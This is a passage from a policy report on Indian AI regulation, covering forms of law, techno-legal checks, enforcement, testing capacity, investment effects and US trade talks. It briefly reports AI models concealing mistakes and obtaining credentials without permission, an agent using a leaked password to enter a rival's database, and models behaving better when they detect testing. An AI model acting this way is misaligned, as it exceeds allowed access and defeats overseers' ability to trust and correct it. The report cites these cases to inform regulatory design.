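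Vaishnaw supports this form most clearly. He wanted the consultation paper to cover psychological risks and said technology companies must take significant responsibility for preventing harm, according to Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month*. A law on those risks might require a company to test how its chatbot answers suicidal teenagers and ensure it directs them to someone who can help. Krishnan gave the best argument against a new Act for deepfakes when he said in July that existing provisions had been adequate.

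A law in this form risks censorship. DW, the German broadcaster, notes that Indian authorities can already order platforms to remove content that is illegal under any Indian law, including laws on national security and public order. If Parliament extended that power to chatbots, officials could pressure developers over their models' answers about politics. A minister already tried this with Google over Gemini in 2024. Parliament could reduce the risk by listing specific harms, such as encouraging self-harm, instead of referring to unlawful content in general.

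### High-risk uses

Duties on high-risk uses fit the government's existing policy best. The *Guidelines* and the finance ministry's Economic Survey both recommend that sector regulators oversee how businesses use AI, though Vaishnaw has not yet proposed duties for any industry.

Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the company TalentiFi-X, argued in Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) that rules should stay voluntary for models but become binding when somebody uses one for hiring, credit, insurance or public services. He called India "overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models" and feared that a blanket law would burden start-ups and the Indian offices of multinationals. He would reconsider if an Indian laboratory trained a model at frontier scale, or if a system used in India caused widespread harm.

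A new Act would add less in health and lending than in hiring. Software that diagnoses disease has counted as a medical device in India since 2020, and its maker needs a licence from the drug regulator. The Reserve Bank can already order lenders to test for bias. But no regulator supervises how private companies choose their staff, so a person rejected by a biased hiring tool has no comparable body to complain to.

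This form does little about severe misuse. A bank can check how a model treats loan applicants, but it has no reason to check whether the same model can help someone attack a power station. Even if it found such a danger, the bank could only stop using the model, which would remain on sale to everyone else.

### Frontier development

Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of AiEnsured, wants binding duties on frontier developers. He told Business Standard that India needs an independent regulator with "the power to demand testing, investigate incidents, order fixes, and delay a release". An industry body could agree on benchmarks, he said, but it could not hold its members to account. Padmanabhuni works in AI testing, so a law that required tests could bring his company business. He is still right about industry bodies, because a company that dislikes their decisions can ignore them.

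Officials have come close to this position without adopting it. Krishnan said in July that AI platforms must follow "safeguards and guardrails", a phrase that could cover almost any requirement. IANS also reported that the government intends to copy neither the European Union's AI Act nor the lighter approach that the United States first took. The main obstacle is the *Guidelines*' principle that India should regulate the applications of AI, not the underlying technology. A duty to test a general-purpose model before anyone has applied it would break with that principle.

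A binding law could require any developer that sells in India to report unexpected behaviour by its models, wherever it happens. Companies can now keep such problems to themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases, including models that concealed mistakes and obtained credentials without permission, Business Standard reported, but the company decided what to disclose. CERT-In's six-hour reporting rule probably would not cover a model that hides a mistake in a Californian laboratory, because nobody in India would have suffered a cyber incident.

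Parliament would also have to define a frontier developer. It could set a threshold for how much computing power a company uses to train a model, which is fairly easy to measure. But training methods improve, so a model below the threshold next year may be as capable as one above it today. A threshold based on what the model can do would last longer, though a company would have to test its model to find out whether the law applied.

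Few Indian developers would reach either threshold soon. The government is supporting 20 Indian models, eight of them small language models, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). A frontier law would therefore burden Indian start-ups very little and fall almost entirely on foreign companies, mostly American ones, which could call it discriminatory.

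### Approval before release

Under an approval system, a developer could not offer a new model in India until the government agreed. MeitY briefly asked for something like this in its March 2024 advisory, and the *Guidelines* later told regulators to avoid mandatory approvals unless they were necessary. Padmanabhuni's proposal is milder, because the developer could offer the model unless the regulator intervened.

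Approval has a great advantage over the other forms because the regulator, not the developer, decides whether test results are good enough. India uses this approach for medical devices. But a device has a stated purpose, so a regulator can check, for example, whether it detects tuberculosis as well as its maker claims. General-purpose models have no such purpose to test against, and developers update them often. A small office would soon have a backlog of applications, and officials could use the delays to bargain for concessions unrelated to safety.

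The United States has made requiring approval before release seem less extreme. ANI's *US-India AI Talks* (2026) cites Indian government sources who said in June 2026 that the United States was working through approvals for AI technology and wanted restrictions in place before wide distribution. But in those talks, Indian officials were asking for reliable access to advanced models. It would be awkward for them to win that access and then make Indian users wait for a second approval from their own government.

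### What technology can check

The *Guidelines* describe the techno-legal approach that Vaishnaw favours as one in which "digital architecture enforces what law requires". An ordinary speed limit relies on police to fine drivers who break it, but the law can also require lorries to have a device that stops them from going above 80 kilometres an hour. The techno-legal approach tries to build the equivalent of that device for AI.

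The government's principal scientific adviser published a white paper on techno-legal AI governance on 23 January 2026. It describes India's existing safeguards as largely reactive. The paper covers five stages in the life of an AI system, according to AMLEGALS's *Top 14 Insights from "Techno Legal Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance"*. A summary by Independent Directors Databank (2026) lists these as collecting data, protecting data in use, training and assessing the model, running it safely, and controlling AI agents. The white paper's tools include audit logs, bias tests, red-teaming and monitoring while the system runs.

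Consent for personal data is the easiest duty to automate. India's Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture, which began in finance, releases a person's data only when a request carries a digital token that proves consent. A version for AI training would make the same check before data reached a developer and leave a record for auditors. The *Guidelines* acknowledge that the privacy tools can make a model perform worse, and that the system has little control over what the model does after training.

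Computers can also enforce exactly stated limits. When a trading algorithm's losses pass a set figure, a circuit breaker can halt it much faster than a human supervisor could. A control can deny an AI agent any password that its owner has not approved. Such a control would have stopped the agent in Pune from using the leaked password to enter the rival's database.

Labelling rules are harder to enforce. Software can confirm that a video carries the required metadata, but a missing label does not prove that the video is genuine, so platforms have to rely on detection software for unlabelled videos. That software flags some genuine videos and misses some AI-generated ones. It also cannot tell whether a realistic clip of a minister is satire or fraud, because that depends on context.

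Bias tests have a similar limit. If a bank has the right data, software can show that the bank approves fewer loans for one caste than for another. A regulator or judge still has to decide whether the bank had a lawful reason.

Frontier testing is the hardest to automate, although the white paper lists red-teaming among its tools. Testers have to think of ways to misuse a model, and if they find none, they may have missed one that a criminal will find. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. The government can require a developer to run a test and keep the log, but software cannot certify that the testers were competent or tried hard.

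Who runs the checks also matters. Vaishnaw wants industry to take the "primary responsibility" for AI's risks, in IANS's words. If companies check themselves and only they can read the logs, the techno-legal approach is still self-regulation, even if the software is better. A law could prevent this by giving regulators the right to inspect the logs and repeat the tests.

### Reaching a developer abroad

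Most of the frontier models that Indians use come from foreign companies. The data protection Act already applies to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in India. Parliament could easily give an AI law the same reach, but enforcing it against a company in San Francisco would be harder.

Local offices give the government somebody to hold responsible. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced Indian offices in 2025. The IT Rules already make large social media companies appoint a compliance officer who lives in India and whom the courts can hold liable, and an AI law could require the same of AI companies. But the staff of a sales office do not decide how the company trains its models, and a company can leave. When CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, ordered VPN companies in 2022 to record their customers' names and addresses, ExpressVPN, NordVPN and Surfshark removed their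 servers from India and kept serving Indians from abroad.

Indian courts could order a data centre in India to stop running a model, but the developer could then serve Indian users from Singapore with a slightly longer delay. India has more leverage over Indian companies that host foreign models. In November 2026 the Indian start-up Sarvam announced a service to run open-weight models, which anyone can download. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan's *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* reports that some of these models came from China. India could require Sarvam to test such a model before offering it, whether or not the Chinese developer cooperated, but it could not stop other people from downloading the same model.

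The government could set safety requirements through **public procurement** without a new Act. *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (Aryan, 2026) reports that Vaishnaw plans a list of companies that may bid for government AI projects, which is meant to ensure safe and defined uses of AI. The government could admit only companies that provide test results and report incidents. Foreign developers have a lot to gain from qualifying, since *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (ANI, 2026) reports that Krishnan has discussed building models such as Anthropic's Claude into India's digital infrastructure. But the same article describes India's fear of losing access to those models, which limits how far the government can push their developers. Procurement rules also would not affect developers that sell only to private customers.

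The government can issue **blocking orders** under Section 69A, as it did in June 2020 against TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps. The section allows blocking on grounds such as national security and public order. These might cover a model that helps with cyberattacks, but they do not cover a developer's failure to file a test report, so Parliament would have to add that ground. Users could get around a block with a VPN, though Kumar reported that in July the government was considering action on VPNs. The larger problem is that blocking a popular model would hurt Indian businesses that had built products on it, so developers may not believe a threat to block them over a minor breach.

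Acting through **app stores** is quicker and does less damage. MeitY asked Google and Apple to take down the apps that disabled e-rickshaws. Removal would keep many ordinary users from installing a chatbot, but they could still open its website, and businesses that connect to the model directly would be unaffected. Google also develops frontier models, so in some cases MeitY would be asking it to remove its own product.

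**Fines** work against companies with assets in India. The Competition Commission fined Google ₹1,337.76 crore (about 13.4 billion rupees) in 2022 for abusing its control of Android, and Google paid after an appeal tribunal upheld the amount. The highest fine under the data protection Act is ₹250 crore (less than $30 million), which a leading AI developer could treat as a cost of doing business. An AI law could instead tie fines to worldwide turnover, as Parliament did for competition cases in 2023. A developer with no Indian assets could still refuse to pay, because American courts generally do not enforce another country's penalties.

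These levers give India a fair chance of enforcing a modest duty, such as sharing test results, against a company that wants Indian customers. They are much weaker if a requirement is so burdensome that the company would rather leave, and they hardly work on a developer that publishes its model for free and sells nothing in India.

### Who could test a frontier model

India has people who could do parts of this work, but no institution that could do all of it. The *Guidelines* give the IndiaAI Safety Institute the job of testing AI systems for risks, but as of October 2026 the government had not formally constituted it. According to a government answer in the upper house (Rajya Sabha, 2024), the first projects to receive money for safe and trusted AI covered bias, privacy, explaining a model's decisions and auditing algorithms. This expertise would help in checking a lending system, but much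 less in finding out whether a model can design a pathogen, which takes biologists and secure facilities.

CERT-In is the most plausible tester for cyber risks, because its staff already handle attacks and have begun to examine advanced foreign models. University groups and private testing firms could help, but funding is limited. In 2023, Britain gave its frontier AI testing team an initial £100 million, more than 50 times the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget for safe and trusted AI.

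Computing power is a smaller problem. By August 2026 the government had approved 9.3 million subsidised GPU hours for 237 projects, ANI reported. That equals about 1,060 GPUs running continuously for a year. Testing takes far less computing than training, so a small share of the existing pool would be enough to test open-weight models. Testers who reach a closed model over the internet use the developer's chips. Vaishnaw has also suggested adding 10,000 GPUs, according to Aryan.

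The hardest part of testing a closed model is getting access. A thorough test needs a copy from before release, preferably without the filters that block dangerous requests, and only the developer can provide one. Testers do not need the source code, so trade agreements that limit demands for it would not by themselves prevent a good test.

India has instead been asking for access as a user. Krishnan said on 3 July that India was talking to the United States about joining Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and companies such as Google and Microsoft work to secure critical software. He said India wanted to "stress-test our systems" against Anthropic's and could do 60–70% of that exercise with models it already had, according to Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). The exercise would show where Indian networks are weak but not whether Anthropic's safeguards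 work, though the staff would learn skills that they could use to test models later. Needing Washington's help to use a model also puts India in a weak position to demand an early copy for inspection.

India could divide the work of testing AI with other countries. Padmanabhuni wants tests that reflect Indian languages, accents, castes and religions, which a laboratory in London is unlikely to do well. For cyber and biological dangers, India could rely more on foreign institutes, because an attack on banking software works the same way in India as in Britain. Vaishnaw's call for the leading AI countries to agree on principles for evaluation could lead to such an arrangement. The opinion piece in Hindustan Times that called for an Indian institute warned that if India waits, others will define AI safety for the developing world. That warning is a good reason for India to build its own tests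 for bias and language, but a weaker reason to repeat every foreign test.

### One dangerous model under each form of law

Suppose an American company releases a model that can find unknown flaws in banking software and write code to exploit them. The company sells access over the internet and has a sales office in Bengaluru. Criminals in a third country then use the model to break into a cooperative bank in Nagpur.

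A law on synthetic content would hardly matter, because the current definition excludes text, and the code the criminals used is text. The law would help only if they had also cloned a manager's voice to trick an employee.

A law on high-risk uses would bind the bank but give the developer no new duty. The Reserve Bank could make banks test their own systems with the strongest models available, much as Krishnan is doing with government systems, and fix any weaknesses they find. This could well prevent the break-in, although a small cooperative bank would need help paying for the work.

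Under a frontier law, the developer would have to look for this ability before release and tell an Indian authority what it found. CERT-In could then warn banks, and the company might have to verify its customers' identities before letting them use the model for security work. India could enforce these duties directly only for sales in India, and the criminals are elsewhere. But the developer would have to test the model only once, and a warning sent to CERT-In would protect the Nagpur bank wherever the attack came from. The law would depend on the company testing carefully and reporting the result honestly, and India would need its own testers to notice if it didn't.

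An approval law would let India refuse the model. The criminals could still buy access in their own country, but Indian banks would lose a tool for finding the flaws first. A refusal would protect India only if other governments also refused, or if the developer responded by changing the model for everyone. Approving the model in stages would make more sense, with CERT-In and the banks getting access before the public. Helberg described a similarly gradual release to trusted partners in June, according to ANI.

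If the developer instead published the model for anyone to download, India could order Sarvam and other Indian hosts not to offer it, but nobody could recall the copies criminals already had. A duty to test before release would help only if the developer obeyed it, and a developer with no business in India has little reason to. The bank's best protection would then be to have found and fixed its own flaws, which the Reserve Bank can already order it to do.

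## Whether binding rules would cost India investment

India has more power over AI developers that invest in the country, but a burdensome law could persuade them to invest elsewhere. Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone have pledged about $80 billion. The evidence suggests that a safety law limited to the largest developers would have little effect on data centres, where most AI investment in India is going. Heavy requirements for every AI company could seriously harm Indian start-ups, and might lead foreign companies to delay some services in India.

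### Pledges and actual spending

Amazon plans to invest $48 billion in India over five years, Microsoft $17.5 billion through 2029 and Google $15 billion over five years, according to IANS's *India's AI ambitions get boost from nearly $80 billion Big Tech investments* (2026). Amazon has earmarked a little over $21 billion of that for AI and cloud infrastructure. The data centre company AirTrunk has announced plans to invest another $30 billion, which the prime minister's office welcomed in PMIndia's *PM highlights remarkable momentum in India’s digital infrastructure journey*.

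Indian groups have set some even larger targets but have spent little of the money so far. These figures come from an October 2026 article in Jagran, a Hindi newspaper, on Adani's lead over its rivals in data centre spending. A billion rupees is a little over $10 million.

| Group | Target (billion rupees) | Invested so far (billion rupees) |
|---|---|---|
| Adani | 9,650 | 84, since 2021 |
| Reliance | 10,000 | 5, since 2023 |
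| Airtel | 95 | 28, since 2013 |

Adani's target covers renewable energy as well as data centres. The spending figures seem to count only what the groups put into their data centre businesses, so actual construction spending could be higher if those businesses also borrowed. Even so, Adani has invested less than 1% of its target and Reliance less than 0.1%.

National totals are also largely plans. In September the government counted about $70 billion of data centre investment under way and another $90 billion in announced projects, according to IANS's *India’s data centre capacity likely to touch 8 GW by 2030* (2026). By comparison, companies invested $13–15 billion between 2020 and 2024, according to *Here’s how AI is driving India's data centre investment pipeline* (2026).

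India has about 1.6 gigawatts (GW) of data centres in operation. In June the property consultancy Knight Frank counted another 8.33 GW in development, nearly two-thirds of it at an early stage, but only 0.32 GW under construction (IANS, *India's data centre pipeline reaches 8.33 GW driven by AI adoption*, 2026). Two months later, Energetica India's *India’s Data Centre Capacity Quadruples to 1.7 GW* (2026) put the amount under construction much higher, at 1.3 GW.

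Forecasts of the cost vary even more. The rating agency Crisil expects investment of just over 3 trillion rupees (about $31 billion) to bring capacity to 7.5 GW by March 2030, according to IANS's *India’s data centre capacity set for 5-fold surge by 2030* (2026). IANS's *India’s data centre capacity expected to jump to 6 GW by 2029* (2026) puts the cost of a smaller expansion at $110 billion. The higher figure probably includes the chips, which cost far more than the buildings.

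Many of these projects will shrink or fail whatever Parliament does. If India passes an AI law in 2027 and a company cancels a data centre in 2028, people will blame the law, even though the company might have cancelled anyway.

### The tax holiday and the IndiaAI Mission

The government has tried to attract data centres mainly through tax. The 2026 budget proposed that foreign cloud companies pay no Indian tax until 31 March 2047 on income from serving customers worldwide through data centres in India. To qualify, a company must sell to Indian customers through an Indian reseller and, according to Bloomberg Government's *India Budget Paved Way for Tech Investment with Tax Certainty*, use an Indian operator that the government has approved.

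The budget also created a tax "safe harbour", unrelated to the one in the IT Act. If a data centre business reports at least a set profit margin, tax officials will generally accept its figures without a detailed audit. The aim is to protect long-term investments from sudden tax changes, according to Takshashila Institution's *Union Budget Proposes Tax Holiday for Global Cloud Services* (2026).

The tax holiday seems to have encouraged investment announcements. The bank Nomura found that newly announced investment in IT services, mostly driven by data centres, reached 4.5% of GDP over twelve months, up from 0.8% a year earlier. Part of the rise came from higher cost estimates for existing projects. Nomura partly credited the tax holiday but warned that power and water shortages could hold projects back, according to Business Standard's *India's data centre boom lifts IT investments, but challenges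 persist* (2026).

The IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget is worth about $1.1 billion, roughly a fourteenth of Google's pledge, but it matters a lot to start-ups. They can rent chips from a shared pool of 38,000 GPUs for less than ₹100 an hour, under half the usual global price, according to PIB's *India AI Stack* (2026), an official summary. The government also funds up to 25% of computing costs for start-ups building Indian models, through grants and equity. In *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*, the columnist Sahdev (2026) objects that computing gets cheaper without public help and that India should spend more on Indian-language data.

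### Why data centres depend little on AI law

Companies choose data centre sites mainly based on cost, power, land and permits. Crisil estimates that building a data centre in India costs about a fifth less than in several competing Asia-Pacific markets, and that rents are 30–35% lower. Customers have signed long-term contracts, often for 15 to 20 years, for nearly half of the planned capacity.

Electricity is the biggest constraint. By the 2030 financial year, data centre capacity could equal about 80% of current peak power demand in Visakhapatnam and about 60% in Mumbai. *Indian states begins to tighten screws on data centers* (Hsiao, 2026) reported in August that the money actually arriving had fallen sharply since June. Hsiao attributes the fall to disputes over environmental clearance, temple land, water and the grid, though an opponent of regulation could connect it to Vaishnaw's first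 call for an AI law, which also came in June.

Crisil published its forecast eleven days after Vaishnaw's speech of 23 October, his clearest call for a law. Crisil expects the pace of construction to depend on power connections, regulatory approvals and how well developers manage their projects. The forecast is only weak evidence that investors would accept an AI law, because they have not seen a draft and may object once they know what it requires.

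An AI safety law need not affect the owner of a data centre, who rents out space and electricity, because its duties would fall on whoever develops or uses a model. The main danger is careless drafting. If the law covered every model that runs on a server in India, an American company using a data centre in Visakhapatnam to serve customers in Germany would have to follow Indian testing rules, and could avoid them by moving the work to Singapore. That would undermine the tax holiday, which is meant to attract this kind of export business. Parliament could avoid the problem by regulating services offered to people in India, wherever the servers are.

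Some binding rules increase demand for data centres. Knight Frank lists data localisation (requirements to store data in India) among the causes of growth, alongside AI and cloud computing. CRN Asia's *India's data centre capacity crosses 1.5 GW as metro hubs drive growth* includes one such rule, the Reserve Bank's mandate on payment data, among the policies that support domestic storage. Data centre owners benefit partly at the expense of companies that could have stored the data more cheaply abroad.

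The payment rule also tested whether foreign companies leave when India enforces a costly requirement. In July 2021 the Reserve Bank barred Mastercard from signing up new customers because it had not complied. Mastercard stayed, satisfied the regulator and regained permission in June 2022. A smaller company with fewer Indian customers might have left.

### Why start-ups and foreign services are more exposed

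Start-ups depend on investors who can easily invest in another country instead. Business Today's *India invested just $15 billion in AI against $757 billion in US* (2026) shows how much less capital India attracts than the US. A law that took a small team a few months to comply with could therefore matter more to a start-up than to a company with a legal department.

Founders can also move their companies abroad. Many Indian start-ups have registered their parent companies in Singapore or the American state of Delaware, partly to raise foreign money more easily. If an AI law applied to everyone who serves Indian customers, founders would have less reason to move, because their companies would still have to comply. They would still find it easier to build for customers in another country.

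Foreign firms that sell AI services, by contrast, can offer a chatbot in India with only a small office there, so if they dislike a law, India may lose a product but little investment in buildings. In the European Union, Meta launched its social network Threads in December 2023, five months after its American launch. Apple held back AI features there in 2024, citing competition rules, and released them later. These cases suggest that firms are more likely to delay a product than to keep it out of a large market permanently.

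Delay can still hurt businesses that rely on a service. Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries after Italy's privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline in 2023. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for getting around the block also rose. Because the study examined a sudden ban, it offers a good argument against blocking orders but provides little evidence about a duty to publish test results.

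### What happened in Europe

The best evidence on how regulation affects technology investment comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compares venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after that date. Relative to American start-ups, European start-ups' weekly deals fell by 17.6%, and the average amount they raised per deal fell by 39.6%.

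Comparing Europe with the United States helps separate the effect of the GDPR from global changes in venture funding, but an American boom would make Europe look worse even if European funding stayed the same. The study also covers only the first few months, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave. In later work, the same economists found larger effects when the investor and the start-up were in different countries. Indian start-ups raise much of their money abroad, so binding rules could affect them in the same way.

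In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel looked at products instead of funding, following 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave and halved the entry of new ones. Some of the lost apps may have misused people's data, and a count of apps cannot measure the benefit of removing them. But the economists' model suggested that users also lost a lot of value.

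*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), by Demirer and colleagues, is the most relevant study for data centres and uses records from a cloud provider. Two years after the GDPR took effect, European firms stored 26% less data than comparable American firms and did 15% less processing. A law that makes data more costly to use can therefore reduce demand for servers. India's data protection Act is already such a law, and an AI safety law would not necessarily add to this effect.

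*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) compared companies around the world by how much they sold to Europeans. It estimated that exposure to the GDPR cut profits by about 8% and sales by 2%, with small technology companies losing the most and the largest ones hardly affected. This supports the *Guidelines*' concern for small firms, and also the case for putting any new duties on large ones.

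Laws specifically on AI are harder to study because they arrived during an investment boom. In 2022 the German organisation appliedAI and its partners asked 113 European AI start-ups about the EU's proposed AI Act. About 16% were considering giving up AI development or moving outside the EU. But their answers did not commit them to doing either, and they had a reason to make the law sound harmful while legislators were still negotiating it. In September 2025, more than a year after the Act entered into force, the French AI company Mistral raised €1.7 billion. It might have raised even more without the Act, so the deal does not show whether the Act reduced investment.

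These results may not carry over to India. The GDPR applies to almost every organisation that handles personal data, whereas a law on frontier AI would cover only a handful of companies, so its effect should be much smaller. A law covering every business that uses AI would be more like the GDPR, and companies would face it while still adapting to the data protection Act. Indian wages are lower, so the same paperwork would cost less, but Indian start-ups have less money to pay for it.

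### What compliance could cost

*Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (Renda and colleagues, 2021), funded by the European Commission, estimated what the Commission's AI Act would cost companies. For a high-risk AI system that costs €170,000 to build, it put the cost of compliance at €29,277 if the company had not already taken any of the required steps. This covers checking data, keeping records, informing users, arranging human oversight and testing for accuracy and robustness.

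A company would have to pay much more if it had no quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products. The study estimated that such a system would cost €193,000–330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain.

A start-up in Bengaluru with 20 employees earning an average of 2 million rupees a year would have a payroll of 40 million rupees, or about €364,000 at ₹110 to the euro. Compliance for one product would cost 8% of that. If the start-up also needed a quality management system, the first-year cost would rise to between 61% and 99% of payroll, which could easily put it out of business.

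The European estimate is too high for India because most of the cost is staff time. If lower Indian wages cut the whole cost by two-thirds, the first-year bill would fall to between 20% and 33% of payroll, still equal to the pay of four to seven full-time compliance staff. But many start-ups already test their products and keep records because their customers insist on it, so they would have less extra work.

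If compliance cost a frontier developer 100 times the start-up's highest bill at European prices, it would come to about €36 million, or roughly $42 million. That is about 0.3% of Google's $15 billion pledge to India, so it is unlikely to decide whether Google invests. A company of that size would worry more about having to delay a release or reveal trade secrets, which this estimate leaves out.

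With a size threshold, the frontier developer would pay the same as before and the start-up would pay nothing directly. The start-up might pay a little more for the model it uses if that model's developer raised prices. It could also benefit, because the developer would have to share test results that the start-up could not afford to produce itself.

A threshold works better for frontier risks than for high-risk uses. Very few small companies can train a model capable of a serious cyberattack, but a 20-person company can sell a biased lending tool to a large bank. Parliament could put the main testing duty on the bank, which already has compliance staff, and ask the start-up only to provide the information the bank needs. Another option is to let start-ups test their products on the IndiaAI Mission's subsidised chips.

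Thresholds can also discourage growth. In France, where extra labour rules apply to companies with 50 or more employees, unusually many companies stop growing at 49. A threshold far above the size of any ordinary start-up, such as one based on the cost of training a frontier model, would largely avoid this.

### Whether clear rules attract investment

Supporters of a law can argue that investors dislike uncertainty more than they dislike rules. The government makes a similar argument for its tax holiday. According to PIB, data centres need "sustained policy certainty" because they are expensive and take years to pay off. *India's Data Centre Revolution* (2026), by the consultancy KPMG, also describes regulation as a possible "competitive advantage". But KPMG sells compliance advice and says in the same passage that regulation creates "ongoing advisory opportunities", so its view should not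 count for much.

Academic research offers better support. Julio and Yook's *Political Uncertainty and Corporate Investment Cycles* (2012) found that companies in 48 countries between 1980 and 2005 invested 4.8% less on average in the year before a national election, when they could not be sure who would make policy. An AI law that companies expect but whose terms they don't yet know could have a similar effect, though its scope would be much narrower than that of a change of government.

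Contact with a regulator may also help small companies raise money. Cornelli and colleagues, in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2020), studied financial start-ups that tested products under the supervision of Britain's financial regulator. After entering the sandbox, they raised about 15% more capital, and their chance of raising any rose by half. The economists compared them with similar companies that entered later, which reduces the risk that the results only reflect the regulator choosing the best companies. Investors may have seen admission as a sign that a product was sound and legal. However, the start-ups volunteered and received help, so compulsory duties without help might not have the same effect.

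Rules could attract customers too. A hospital may hesitate to buy a diagnostic tool if it cannot tell whether the tool is safe or who would be liable for its mistakes. A recognised test and a clear rule on liability would make it easier to buy from an unknown start-up. This effect is plausible, but no study cited here measures it for AI, and a voluntary certificate might provide much of the same benefit.

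The argument for clarity supports only a clear law. A statute that required companies to make AI "safe" but left MeitY to define the word later would add legal risk without making clear what they must do. A law that the ministry could tighten overnight through advisories would do the same. Investors already face similar uncertainty, because the government has said since June that a law is needed, and six months later they still do not know whether it would cover deepfakes, lending software or frontier models.

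## Whether US trade pressure changes Indian digital rules

An AI law could also affect India's exports. The United States is deciding what tariffs to charge on Indian goods while it negotiates a bilateral trade agreement (BTA) with India, and a law on frontier models would mostly bind American companies. In past disputes, India has given way most readily when Washington named a particular rule, threatened a penalty for keeping it and asked for something India could give up with little loss. No public document cited here shows Washington asking India not to pass an AI law.

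### What India promised in February 2026

Prime Minister Modi and President Trump launched the BTA talks in February 2025. A month later, officials agreed that the talks would cover tariffs, non-tariff barriers (rules, other than customs duties, that obstruct exports) and binding commitments in several other areas, according to Rediff's *India, US to continue efforts to finalise interim trade deal* (2026). Later that year, Trump raised the tariff on Indian goods to 50%. Half of this was a penalty for buying Russian oil, The Wire reports.

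In early February 2026 the two governments announced a framework for an interim deal, published in India as the Ministry of Commerce & Industry's *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026). The United States promised an 18% tariff on Indian goods, and India promised to cut its duties on American industrial goods and many farm products. Both governments committed to address "discriminatory or burdensome practices and other barriers to digital trade" and to work towards digital trade rules in the BTA. They did not define "burdensome" or mention AI laws.

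India also agreed to decide, within six months of the deal taking effect, whether to accept American or international standards and tests in certain sectors, which the governments have not yet identified. If AI were one of them, India could face pressure to accept an American safety test in place of its own.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists "good regulatory practices" among the topics left for later talks. Trade agreements with a chapter of that name usually require governments to publish draft rules, take comments and explain their decisions. Such a chapter would have been hard to reconcile with MeitY's March 2024 advisory on AI models, which took effect immediately, but it would not stop Parliament from passing a law after a proper consultation.

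The White House had to correct its fact sheet within days. The first version included the sentence "India will remove its digital services taxes", according to Firstpost. Indian officials objected, TaxTMI reports, and the White House replaced the sentence with a commitment to negotiate digital trade rules. It also removed pulses from the list of farm products and changed India's pledge to buy American goods from "will purchase" to "intends", according to Outlook Business' *From Pulses to Digital Taxes*. India evidently was willing to contest the wording of a deal it badly wanted, at least privately.

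The promised 18% rate did not take effect immediately. Customs instructions on 9 February kept the tariff at 25%, according to the American law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). Later that month, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law the president had used did not give him the power to impose these tariffs. India then decided to wait for the new US tariff system before signing.

### The barriers report and the new tariffs

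On 31 March the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates for the United States, sent Congress and the president its annual report on foreign trade barriers. The report is meant to describe significant barriers and what the administration is doing about them (USTR 2026).

The complaints about India's digital rules mostly concerned platforms and data. USTR objected that the IT Rules make individual employees criminally liable, set "impractical compliance deadlines" and have led to takedown requests that "appear politically motivated", according to Rediff's *US raises concerns over India's data protection, internet shutdown policies* (2026). It also criticised India's power to restrict transfers of personal data to particular countries, the Reserve Bank's requirement to store payment data in India, and internet shutdowns. Business Today (2026) reports that USTR also complained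 of digital payment policies that seem to favour Indian suppliers. Neither account of the USTR report mentions a complaint about AI regulation.

Indian officials played down the report, circulating a comparison with the 2025 edition and pointing out that the sections on digital trade were "largely the same", according to The Wire (2026). *India's Digital Regulation in Focus*, by the American law firm Sidley, advises companies to read the complaints as part of the trade talks. Both views are reasonable, because American negotiators can use tariffs to press complaints they have made for years.

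After the Supreme Court ruling, the administration turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets USTR respond to foreign practices that are "unjustifiable, unreasonable, or discriminatory" and that burden American commerce (USTR 2026). The tariff on Indian goods has changed several times as a result.

| Date | Additional tariff on most Indian goods | Status |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 50% | In force until February 2026 |
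| February 2026 | 18% | Promised in the framework, but customs officials continued to charge 25% |
| 24 July 2026 | 10% | In force, as a response to forced labour |
| 25 November 2026 | 25%, or 17% with a trade deal | Proposed, as a response to excess industrial capacity |

The July tariff is a good test of American pressure because the US demand was specific. On 2 June USTR proposed a 12.5% tariff on countries that did not prohibit imports made with forced labour, and a lower rate for those that did. India added a prohibition to its foreign trade policy 41 days later, and USTR put it in the 10% group, according to Economic Laws Practice's *USTR Finalises Section 301 Forced Labour Tariffs* (2026). Cambodia, Guatemala, Honduras, Sri Lanka, and Trinidad and Tobago also adopted prohibitions after the proposal, so India was probably responding to it.

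India conceded very little. According to Economic Laws Practice, the change allows the government to ban goods made with forced labour, so officials can still decide when to do so. In return, India avoided an extra 2.5 percentage points of tariff. If the extra tariff applied to all $87 billion of India's annual goods exports to the United States, it would come to about $2.2 billion a year, but the real figure is lower because many products are exempt.

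### AI in the autumn talks

By June, trade negotiators were discussing digital taxes, data localisation and the regulation of online platforms. India insisted on keeping the final say over its own governance, according to The Week's *The last mile home* (2026).

Outlook Business reports that in August India was considering concessions on data governance and market access for digital services, but had not decided on any. It also says the February framework referred to data flows and data localisation. The official joint statement mentions neither, so a concession on either would go beyond what India specifically promised in February.

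In November at least three senior USTR officials met with several ministries in New Delhi, including MeitY. The agenda included AI, intellectual property, financial services and the "creative economy", according to Business Standard. The details of the AI discussion are not public, but given the other topics, it may have been about copyright in training data rather than safety.

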